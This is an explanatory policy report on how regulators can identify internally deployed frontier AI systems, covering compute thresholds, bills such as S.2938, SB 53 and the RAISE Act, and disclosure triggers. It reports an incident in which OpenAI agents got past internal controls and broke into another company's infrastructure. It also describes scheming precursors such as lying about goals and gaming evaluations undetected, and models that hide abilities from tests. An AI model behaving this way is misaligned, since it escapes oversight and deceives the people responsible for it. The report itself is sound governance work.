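# How regulators find out which AI systems exist before they can demand information about them

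## Why a power to demand information needs a known target

A compulsory information power is a legal power to require a company to provide documents, data, code or access to a model, with a penalty for refusal. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have enacted or proposed such powers over the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). To use one, an official must address the demand to a particular company and say what it concerns. That is easy when the AI is a product on sale, but if a company has built a system only for its own staff, the official may not know it exists.

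From early on, policy researchers treated finding out what AI developers were building as a separate task from setting and enforcing rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies, proposed safety standards, mechanisms to make developers comply with them, and registration and reporting requirements to show regulators what was being built. Without such requirements, an authority with strong enforcement powers may not know which developers to use them on.

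### Models, weights and internal deployment

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Training runs the program over a large body of text, code, images or other material (the training data) and adjusts billions of numbers inside it (the weights) until its outputs improve. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so a demand for weights is about the most intrusive that an authority can make. The models at issue here are foundation models, which learn from broad data and which developers can then adapt to many different tasks. The term "AI system" usually means a model together with the software around it, including the interface, the tools it can call and the files it can open.

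A law needs a way to identify the models it covers. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anderljung and colleagues suggested using a very large amount of compute as an initial test for which models matter. They added that compute should not remain the only test, because good data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. The New York and California laws on frontier models set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The exact figure for any given model is in the developer's records.

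Internal deployment means making a model or system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish it from external deployment, where customers or the public get access, and from development, where a tool has been built but is not yet in use. An internally deployed system already performs tasks and produces value, but only for its developer. Their examples include coding assistants with access to a company's private code. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI wrote about 90 per cent of his company's code. Other examples are OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and Elon Musk's announcement that the model Grok would read every post on his social network X to match users with content.

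An AI system used inside a company can differ a good deal from a public product built on the same model. Developers train the public version to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Their own researchers often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and they may let it write code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An official who has studied the public chatbot therefore knows rather little about the version used inside the company.

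A public release lets that official learn about a system without relying on the developer's goodwill. The product appears on the market, users report what it does, researchers test it, journalists write about it, and competitors examine it. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment produces none of these signs, so information gets out only when the company chooses to release it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where the Food and Drug Administration receives trial protocols before and during testing.

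Internal use does give some signs, so the claim that it gives none is too strong if taken literally. The examples of Anthropic, OpenAI and Grok all come from public remarks by the heads of those companies. Accidents can also reveal internal activity. The news outlet CNA reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got past the company's internal controls and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. But officials can seldom learn from a chief executive's boast which model is in use, how much compute went into it or what permissions it has, and waiting for each system to cause an incident is a poor way to compile a list of them.

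### The circularity argument

Kwon and Casper start from the order in which a regulator normally works:

1. The authority establishes jurisdiction, meaning that the law applies to this company and this activity.
2. It compels the company to disclose information.
3. It assesses from that information whether the company complies.
4. It enforces the law if the company does not.

They argue that the sequence fails at the first step for an internal system. Jurisdiction depends on the system's training compute, its capabilities, what the company uses it for and whether the company has deployed it. Only the developer knows these facts. The authority would use compulsory disclosure to get them, but it cannot compel disclosure until it has used those same facts to establish jurisdiction.

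Suppose a law covers anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company trains a model with three times that many and gives it to its own research department. The law now covers the company, but the authority needs the training records to show this, and only covered developers are obliged to hand them over.

This circle may come from a limit on legal power or from a shortage of evidence, and the two call for different remedies. Legal power is the obstacle if the statute allows demands only against developers that the authority has already proved are covered. If the statute instead puts the duty on every covered developer, whether or not the authority has heard of it, the authority can write to anyone, and a covered company that refuses breaks the law. The obstacle is then evidence, because the authority has no reason to write to one company rather than another and no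 proof to offer if a company replies that the law does not apply to it. In the bill that Kwon and Casper use as their main example, the obstacle is mostly a shortage of evidence, although they often write as though it were a limit on legal power.

Their case also rests on a reading of four legal frameworks (the EU AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill), which shows where an internal system could escape notice. They do not document an authority that tried to find such a system and failed, so their argument identifies a gap in the legal texts but does not establish how often developers' systems have gone unnoticed because of it.

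### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S.2938), on 29 September 2025. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment. The programme would test advanced systems, some in classified settings, for the likelihood of incidents such as loss of human control or deception of operators. The Secretary of Energy would use the results to recommend to Congress a permanent scheme of federal oversight. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

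Four provisions decide what the Secretary could learn about an internal system.

Section 3(1) defines an advanced artificial intelligence system as one trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it.

Section 3(7) defines a covered developer as any person that "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system intended for commerce between states or with other countries, and it counts preparing to start a training run among those activities. The definition does not require the developer to release anything, and the reference to training runs suggests that the sponsors wanted coverage to begin early. The wording does not fully achieve this, because section 3(1) refers to a system that "was trained" above the threshold,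 and a run that has just begun has not yet produced one.

Section 4(a) requires every covered developer to participate in the programme and to give the Secretary, on request, whatever is needed to carry it out. That may include the code, training data, weights, interface and detailed information about training and architecture.

Section 4(b) bars anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying with section 4(a). Section 4(c) sets a fine of at least one million dollars a day for violating either subsection.

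Section 3(8) of the bill limits "deploy" to releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". A company that runs a system on its own servers for its own employees doesn't meet this definition, however heavily it relies on the system. The ban on deployment in section 4(b) is therefore a serious threat to a company that wants to sell its model, but has no effect on one that intends to keep the model to itself.

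Kwon and Casper conclude in their summary table that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems used only inside the company, which goes further than the text supports. The daily fine applies to breaches of section 4(a) as well as to unlawful deployment, so a covered developer that refused a request about an internal system would owe at least a million dollars a day even if it never released anything. The deployment ban could also apply indirectly, because it depends on whether the *person* complies with section 4(a), not on whether they comply for each system. On the natural reading, a company that sells one advanced system and refuses the Secretary's request about another, internal one would lose the right to go on deploying the first.

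Kwon and Casper are right that the bill lacks a way to detect systems. The duty to supply material begins with a request, and the Secretary cannot write a sensible request about a system that nobody outside the company has heard of. They write that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of its duty to participate, and the Secretary would learn of it only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

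The bill separately requires developers to "participate in the program," but it does not tell them to file a form, meet a deadline, or supply a list of their systems. A court might still read this duty as requiring a developer to come forward. However, a developer that had never received a letter could argue with some plausibility that it was ready to participate and that no one had asked it to.

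The bill's sponsors seem to have wanted developers to submit information without being asked. The press release from Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), described a programme that would require developers to submit product information to the department before deploying new technology. The bill's text contains no such duty. Even if it did, a duty tied to deployment would miss systems that companies never deploy, as the bill defines the term.

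S.2938 has made little visible progress. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee on introduction. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that almost a year later, on 15 September 2026, its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote. By then the House Speaker had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that those elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the Congress that meets in January 2027. If S.2938 has not passed by then, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

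Later federal bills also tend to focus on release. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before their initial release, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. The Frontier Act, a House bill, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. But it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's internal use of a model on finding that the use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). To make that finding, the Secretary would first have to know that the model exists and what it can do.

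### Developers, systems and capabilities

A regulator may not know which developers the law covers, which systems those developers have, or what the systems can do. Kwon and Casper sometimes treat these as the same problem, but solving one can leave the others unsolved.

Ignorance about developers is the most basic kind, because a regulator cannot send a demand to a company it cannot name. Under S.2938, the regulator would need to know whether a company has trained, owns or has substantially modified a system above 10^26 operations. Officials are much less likely to notice and investigate a company that trained a large model purely for its own trading, drug research or advertising than one that sells access to a leading chatbot. Registration addresses this by requiring developers to identify themselves to the authority, and New York has adopted a version of it. Kwon and Casper point out that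 such a register shows which developers are covered but not what internal systems they operate.

An authority that knows the developer may still not know its systems, and even counting them is difficult. Outside customers want a stable product, which pushes a developer towards numbered versions and release dates, but nothing similar applies to models used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper describe internal models that engineers keep retraining on company data, connect to other models, or split into variants that serve different purposes and change independently. A developer might, for example, take one model above the threshold and make a helpful-only copy, a copy trained on its private code and a copy that can launch training runs. S.2938 defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", so the developer could report one system or four. Whichever number it chose, a change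 to one copy the next week could make the description out of date.

A developer may not know all of its model's capabilities. According to Anderljung and colleagues, dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, so a developer could hand over every document it has without revealing them. Someone has to test the model to find them, which is a good reason for S.2938 to cover the weights as well as the documents. With the weights, the department's own evaluators could run the system.

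Developers can often keep what they do find out to themselves. CNA reported in September 2026 that the United States had no broad legal requirement to publicly disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities where no concrete harm had resulted. General rules cover some incidents. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material to investors. But a company may not have to disclose a worrying result in an internal test if there was no breach and no customer was injured. At a Senate hearing that month, Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, urged government and companies to share more with the public about frontier capabilities, safeguards and incidents (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026).

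How much each gap matters for jurisdiction depends on how the law decides which systems it covers. S.2938 uses compute, so the Secretary can establish that a system is covered without knowing anything about its abilities. Under a law with a capability threshold, duties begin at a stated level of ability, so a regulator that doesn't know what a system can do can't tell whether the law applies. This makes the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe much worse, because the developer holds the test results that would show the system is covered.

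### Asking the companies that everybody knows

An official might object that this problem is exaggerated. Training a model with 10^26 operations takes so much expensive hardware that few companies can do it, and most of them are well known. Three days after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, the magazine Reason (2025) named OpenAI and xAI as developers the bill would cover. The Secretary of Energy could ask each company capable of such training for a list of every system it has trained above the threshold, released or not.

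This reply is strong in the case of S.2938. The duty in section 4(a) falls on the developer, and a single released model above the threshold is enough to show that a company is a covered developer. The Secretary may then ask for anything necessary to carry out the programme. The bill's list of code, data and weights begins with "may include", so it is not exhaustive, and an inventory of advanced systems looks necessary to a programme that evaluates them. A company that withheld the inventory would face the daily fine and the threat to its existing products. The Secretary could also repeat the request every month. For a company with a known product, then, the circularity argument shows only that the bill omits a routine question, which a competent official could ask by letter.

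The reply weakens once the law limits the demand to models that already fall within its scope. Suppose an authority asks a well-known company for a list of all its models under a statute that covers only those placed on the market. The company can lawfully list the three models it sells and omit a more capable one that its researchers use, because the statute does not cover the fourth. The authority cannot demand the omitted model's records to check whether the company classified it correctly, since its right to those records depends on the same classification.

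The EU AI Act shows how such a dispute could arise even with a well-known company. Its provision on scope mentions general-purpose AI models only in connection with placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper think most models in operational internal use would be covered anyway, because a recital (an explanatory passage without the force of an article) treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But they also call the key boundaries untested. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, a provider asked for a complete list of its models can argue for leaving the internal ones off.

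S.2938 has a milder form of the same weakness at its threshold. Suppose a company estimates that an internal model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, just under the 10^26 threshold, and leaves it out when asked for its advanced systems. The estimate may be honest, or it may omit a later round of training that would carry the model past the threshold. The Secretary would want to see the calculation, but the company could object that records of a system below the threshold are not necessary to a programme for systems above it. It could also object to a request about a research model that only its own staff use, arguing that such a model is not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper say only that such a system would "arguably" be covered.

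A drafter can close most of this gap by letting the authority demand information from developers before it is known whether the law's other duties apply to them. The statute could let the authority require any AI developer to list every model trained above some lower threshold, say 10^25 operations, with the compute estimate for each and where the company uses it. The authority, rather than the company, would then use this information to decide which models the law covers. S.2938 has no such clause.

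Even to use that clause, a regulator would need to know which companies to write to, and the fame of the leading developers is weaker evidence than it seems that all developers are known. Reason could name OpenAI and xAI because both companies offer their models to the public. A developer that has never released a model is harder to notice, and therefore harder to regulate. There may be few such developers, because training at this scale requires so much hardware, and buying it leaves traces with suppliers and cloud providers. S.2938 defers the work of following those traces. It would give the Secretary 360 days from enactment to outline for Congress proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud deployments.

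## Deciding which unreleased systems must be disclosed

Developers constantly train small experimental models, and a regulator has no use for a list of them all. A disclosure law therefore needs a trigger, a fact about a system that creates the duty to report it. The main candidates are the compute used to train the system, the abilities it shows in tests, the work the developer gives it, and the compute used to run it.

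California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. The department must consider how early developers can know that the definition covers them, how easily they can work this out, and whether others can verify the answer. It took public comments until June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. Outside verification is difficult for internal systems, whatever criterion triggers disclosure.

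| Trigger | Who can measure it | When the answer is available | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; outsiders only roughly | Before training, as a plan | Efficient models; gains from tools and longer running time | Large models with ordinary abilities |
| Tested capability | Anyone with access to the model, at first only the developer | After someone runs the tests | Untested and badly tested models | Models that pass a test but could do little harm in practice |
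| Kind of use | The developer | Gradually, as staff come to rely on the system | Models in storage; uses that the law does not list | Weak models in sensitive places |
| Compute spent running the model | The developer, from its logs | Only after use has begun | Brief but dangerous use | Heavy routine work |

### Counting training compute

Suppose a company trains a language model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and "active" refers to the part of them that the model uses for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to run the token through the model, and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is

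6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The company can do this calculation before it starts training, which is the main attraction of using compute as a trigger. The result is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but less than a fifth of the 10^26 threshold in the American laws.

The company then improves the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This takes another 9 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much as the original run, and brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26. That total is just over the threshold in the American laws, but the model is well below it if only the original run counts.

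California's and New York's definitions both count the computing power used for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" as well as for the original training run. New York's definition appears in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The definition in S.2938 refers only to a system trained using more than 10^26 operations, which leaves more room for argument about whether later modifications count.

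The total passes 10^26 when the reinforcement learning is about 91 per cent complete, and by then the company's researchers may have used the model for months. The two state laws partly address this by treating a company as a frontier developer once it has started training and "intends to use" enough compute. A company that planned both stages from the start is a frontier developer as soon as training begins, but one that set its reinforcement learning budget only after seeing the first results becomes one later. Even after a company qualifies, the words "was trained" cause the same difficulty as in S.2938, and duties that concern the model itself may not begin until the model passes the threshold.

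An official would struggle to check the company's calculation from outside. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates undisclosed training compute by comparing a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. On average these estimates are wrong by a factor of 2.2. An error of that size could put the estimate for the invented model as low as 4.9 × 10^25 or as high as 2.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, and an internal system has no public scores to compare. The National Law Review advised developers in November 2026 to prepare a memorandum of the assumptions behind their compute figures. The official could sensibly ask for that memorandum first.

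Sometimes even the developer doesn't know whether a rule applies to it. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models whose weights Alibaba publishes. If Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen for customer service and had to count the compute Alibaba used to train Qwen as well as its own, it might become a large frontier developer. Neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used.

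Curl would count the cumulative compute but limit the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would exempt Airbnb. It would also exempt a trading firm or drug company that built a powerful system on someone else's weights for its own use.

### Whether a fixed compute line lasts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold gradually exempts more capable models. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the historical pace at a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match the hypothetical model with less than 10^26 FLOP after about two months, and with less than 10^25 after about four and a half years. The 16-month figure is historical and does not measure recent models. If efficiency now improves twice as fast, the four and a half years shrink to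 a little over two.

Epoch AI's check of its own method, using data to mid-2025, gives some direct evidence that ability follows compute only loosely. Epoch estimated models' training compute from their scores and compared the estimates with the known figures. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU line, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is over it. DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model with 4.6 times its real compute. Meta's Llama-3 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 but scored like a model trained with 2.6 × 10^25. These comparisons show a wide spread among models of roughly the same generation, but they don't give a rate of change, so they can't establish how quickly the 10^26 line will fail.

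A description of where a compute threshold sits relative to the frontier can go out of date even sooner. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2025, described 10^26 FLOP as above the frontier and 10^25 FLOP as at it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok-3, which it had released the month before.

Developers can also make a model more capable in ways that add little to its compute count. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine fine-tuning, the reuse of one model to train another, the expansion of an existing model, and inference (the compute spent when a model runs). Distillation, a kind of reuse in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", is the most awkward to write rules for. If the invented model taught a student with 20 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens, training the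 student would take only 6 × 10^23 FLOP, far below either threshold. Curl suggests that officials may have to add the teacher's compute, which would bring the student's total to about 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP. But that rule would also cover every small, weak model that learned from a strong one.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) goes further and argues that models are a poor target for regulation. Powerful systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend partly on that software and on the computing power used to run them. A law that measures only training compute would treat a model the same whether it runs on its own or directs a hundred automated researchers.

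There are good reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger, but a disclosure law can still use it as a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends using a compute threshold this way, to prompt further scrutiny. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer fills in a short, unnecessary entry. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, so the threshold should be low and somebody should have the power to change it.

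The Institute for Law & AI considers updating to be perhaps the most important part of an AI policy, because a law that isn't updated may soon stop covering what it was meant to cover. In the EU, the Commission can amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the AI Act expressly mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. In California, the statute only lets the Department of Technology send annual recommendations to the Legislature, although Curl writes that the Department can update the definition. In New York, the office in charge of the RAISE Act must include any recommended changes in an annual report from 2028.

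Another option is "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for gains in efficiency. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP by methods twice as efficient as those of a chosen base year would count as 10^26 FLOP. This would slow the drift, but someone would have to judge how efficient each developer's methods are, and developers keep their best methods secret. The measure would also lose much of the simplicity that makes compute attractive.

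### From a test result to a legal duty

A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do. Suppose a law requires notice of any model that can break into a company's computer network without human help. Someone must turn that description into a test, such as breaking into forty simulated networks, and choose a passing mark, such as success on half of them. The rules must also specify which version of the model is tested, which tools it may use, how long it may run and how many attempts it gets.

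Those details can decide the result. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of breaking into any given network on a single attempt. It will break into about 10 per cent of networks if it gets one attempt at each, and about 65 per cent if it gets ten independent attempts at each (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). The first result is far below the threshold and the second is comfortably above it, so if the law lets the developer choose the protocol, the developer can largely choose whether it has anything to report.

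The developer also sees the result first, since nobody else can run an internal model until the developer gives them access. It can repeat a test it thinks went wrong, dispute the scoring, or keep training the model while its staff discuss what the score means. Some of this is ordinary scientific care, but all of it delays the notice, because the deadline is counted from when the developer accepts the result.

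If developers must report a model only once a test shows it has the ability, a developer that never runs the test never has to report. If the duty instead begins as soon as the model has the ability, the developer may be breaking the law without knowing it. The authority could then prove a breach only by testing the model, which it may not know exists.

Weak testing is harder to detect than no testing because it produces records that look adequate. A company could test the public version of a model, which refuses to help with break-ins, and report a low score while its researchers use the helpful-only version. Kwon and Casper also warn that companies may train models to do well on the evaluations. If a low score exempts a company from a duty, the company has an incentive to train its models to score low.

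A drafter can reduce these problems by combining capability with compute. The EU AI Act does this by presuming that a model trained with more than a certain amount of compute has high-impact capabilities. The presumption stands until the provider produces evidence to the contrary, so a provider gains nothing by running no tests. The same approach would work for internal systems if the statute also set a minimum testing protocol, including a test of the least restricted version that staff can use. The presumption does not cover a highly efficient model trained with less compute than the threshold.

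The California and New York laws require each large frontier developer to define its own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish a framework that explains them. Neither law requires the developer to tell the state when an internal model crosses a threshold, though the crossing might appear in the periodic summaries it sends of its assessments of risk from internal use. A developer would have to give prompt notice only if its framework promised it. New York can seek a penalty of up to a million dollars for a first violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework.

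### Earlier warning from precursory capabilities

Even with honest tests, a high threshold gives little warning. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, December 2024) proposed that developers report the smaller abilities that appear before a model reaches the threshold. Pistillo and Stix both worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Their scheme built on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by leading developers, including one to share more detailed information with governments or other trusted bodies.

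Pistillo and Stix found that existing arrangements were vague about what developers should disclose and produced the information too late. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the document describing its safety tests until August. They thought even the AI Act's two-week limit for notifying the Commission of a high-impact capability was too long.

Pistillo and Stix define a precursory capability as a skill that a more dangerous one requires. They give the example of a burglar, who can't open a vault without locksmithing skills and can't learn locksmithing without good hand-eye coordination. The idea comes from event-tree analysis in nuclear safety, where engineers trace the steps that lead to an accident. They propose arranging the precursors to each dangerous capability in zones leading towards a "red line", a level of risk that nobody should accept without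 adequate safeguards.

The worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In the early zones, a model can reason about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Further on, it can reason that it will do better if nobody discovers its goals. Later it can lie about its abilities and goals, and near the red line it can lie about its goals even under strong oversight. The last precursor before the red line is the ability to game evaluations without anyone noticing.

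Developers would report each precursor when they first found it in their own tests, before any release. The reports would go to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries had set up to study advanced AI. The institutes would share the information with their counterparts abroad and protect it more strictly as a model came closer to a red line, classifying it if necessary.

The scheme has a weakness at each end if used as a legal trigger. A duty to report the earliest precursors would cover many harmless models, since many models can presumably reason about themselves. At the other end, a model that can hide its abilities may evade the tests meant to detect this, and its developer would then not report it. The middle zones are the most useful, provided that experts can agree which skills are necessary steps. Pistillo and Stix offered their example only as an illustration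 and left it to others to identify those skills.

The later laws adopted little of this. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a developer to set "multiple-tiered thresholds", and the EU's code of practice lets signatories define tiers of risk. These tiers resemble the zones, but each developer sets its own. Neither state law contains a common list of precursors or a duty to report one when it appears. Pistillo and Stix turned to internal deployment more directly in a 2025 primer on its governance, written with others, which Kwon and Casper draw on.

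### Kind of use and the word "extensively"

The danger of an internal system depends heavily on what the company lets it do, so a law could use that to decide which systems must be disclosed. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether a system performs consequential work that the organisation relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure, or operates with reduced safeguards. A model that designs experiments and starts training runs would qualify even if it took relatively little compute to train.

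Only the developer can observe most internal use of a model, and it is often unclear when that use begins. A researcher might try a model on one experiment in January, five colleagues might copy the idea in February, and by April the team could depend on it without anyone having decided to deploy it. A disclosure rule triggered by internal use also misses a powerful model that is stored but unused, even though a thief could still take its weights. The rule does cover some trivial systems, such as an old model with permission to restart a server.

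California and New York laws contain a kind of use trigger. Large frontier developers must explain in their frameworks how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper list several things it could refer to, including the duration or volume of use, the degree of integration and the company's reliance on the outputs.

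These readings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 5,000 employees use one model to draft emails, while ten researchers use another to write training code and launch the runs. In ordinary English, only the first model is in extensive use, but the second deserves the review far more.

The word "extensively" appears only in the clause about reviewing assessments before a decision, so Kwon and Casper overstate its importance when they describe it as the threshold for regulatory obligations. It doesn't qualify the duty to manage catastrophic risk from internal use or the duty to send the state summaries of risk assessments. The word can still indirectly affect how much the state receives, because a developer has to summarise only "any assessment" it has made. A company that decides its use is not extensive may skip the review and so have less to send.

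The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that when a law leaves a technical term unclear, some companies do more than they need to, others break the law by accident, and the courts have to resolve the ambiguity at public expense. The word "extensively" could cause all of these problems, but there is also an argument for vague wording. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend that legislators begin mostly with broad principles and move towards specific rules later, because rules for a new technology go out of date quickly.

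Their advice depends on regulators and third parties closely overseeing how developers apply the principles. A regulator can't supervise how a company interprets "extensively" for a system the regulator has never heard of. The trigger for disclosure should therefore be more specific than the duties that follow it. For instance, a statute could define reportable use as starting on the day a developer lets a model change production code, start training runs or direct other AI systems without a person approving each step. An engineer has to switch these settings on, which leaves a dated record.

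### Compute spent running the model

Kwon and Casper also mention a more mechanical trigger, the cumulative compute spent on running a model. They think it would be harder to game than a test based on kinds of use, and it would limit how much a company could run a system before complying with the law.

A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it reads or writes, so the hypothetical model needs about 4 × 10^11 operations per token. If the company's staff and automated agents run 50 billion tokens a day through it, they use 2 × 10^22 operations a day and would reach a limit of 10^24 after 50 days, or 10^25 after 500. The developer's computers can log this total automatically.

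But usage volume is a poor guide to danger. An internal model that sorts every post on a large social network might reach the limit within weeks, while an agent that broke into another company's servers on its first day would still be far below it. A company could also restart the count by copying the model under a new name, unless the law counted all copies together. This trigger is most useful as a backstop, because it would force a company to report a heavily used system even if the company still considered it an experiment.

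### What counts as one system

Every trigger has to apply to some unit, and internal models are hard to divide into units. Suppose the company makes two copies of its original 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP model and gives each one 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, one in programming and the other in biology. Each copy has a total of 6.8 × 10^25, well below the American threshold, but the family as a whole has used 1.18 × 10^26, which is above it. On the natural reading of the state definitions, which add later training to the run that came before it, neither copy is a frontier model. The company could then write software that passes tasks between the two. The combination might do as much as a single larger model, yet the company would still have no frontier model under the law.

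California considered a broader approach in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. It would have set a separate compute threshold for models made by fine-tuning a covered model. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill also defined "post-training modification" broadly to include giving a model access to tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. SB 53 has no equivalent, except that it counts the compute used for later training and other material modifications.

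Gradual change causes a similar difficulty. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and adds tools every day through February. By March the system may be much more capable, but the company can call each change immaterial. Under the EU's code of practice, a provider must update its report on a model when capabilities change materially, including through extra tools or more inference compute, but the provider judges whether a change is material. The state laws require a developer to explain when it considers a model "substantially modified". That explanation only determines when the developer must publish a new report on a model it deploys to outsiders, so it doesn't apply to a purely internal model, however much the model changes.

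Part of the answer is to compare each version with the last one disclosed instead of the one before it. Suppose a law treats a rise of five points on a standard test as material, and weekly fine-tuning adds one point. The company would never have to report a change if each version were compared with the previous week's, but it would have to report every five weeks if each were compared with the last one disclosed. For variants, the law could treat a model and its copies as one family. The developer would enter the original model once and list under it each copy in regular use, with that copy's extra training and permissions. The authority would then add up the compute for the whole family.

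### How many models each line would catch

Companies object to low thresholds because of the paperwork, and the objection has some merit if the law covers hundreds of small developers. So far, the number of large models and their developers is small. Epoch AI's list, through mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from about a dozen developers. Only two have a numerical estimate above 10^26, and one of those estimates is speculative. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast how these numbers will grow.

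| Line | Mid-2025, identified | End of 2026, forecast | End of 2028, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | about 77 | 165 (high estimate 306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | about 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) | 81 (high estimate 148) |

The yearly growth rates in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply that 77 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI forecasts that 30 will have passed 10^26. On these forecasts, lowering the reporting threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 at that point would add fewer than 50 models. If the number of developers had doubled since 2025 to about two dozen, each would have about three models to report on average.

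These counts cover only public models, so they probably understate what a disclosure law would find. Epoch AI assumes that the largest models of any period will usually become known. That is reasonable for models that companies sell access to, but uncertain for internal systems. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later versions as one. If each of the 77 models had five internal variants, the authority would receive 385 entries on top of the originals. The invented model, which passes 10^26 only with reinforcement learning, might not appear in the forecast for that threshold.

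A small office could handle that many one-page entries giving a model's name, compute, uses and permissions, but not that many full risk assessments. The sensible course is to ask for the short entry at 10^25 and the full assessment only for models that also pass a higher compute line, show a listed capability or have one of the sensitive permissions.

Epoch AI expects more than 200 public models trained with over 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, and concludes that regulators will have to handle large numbers of models or raise the threshold. If they raise it, they will drop models as capable as ones they once thought worth listing, at a time when developers need less and less compute to build such models.

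## Registering the developers

An authority can start by listing companies, before anyone decides how to count their models. New York's RAISE Act, for example, requires large developers to register.

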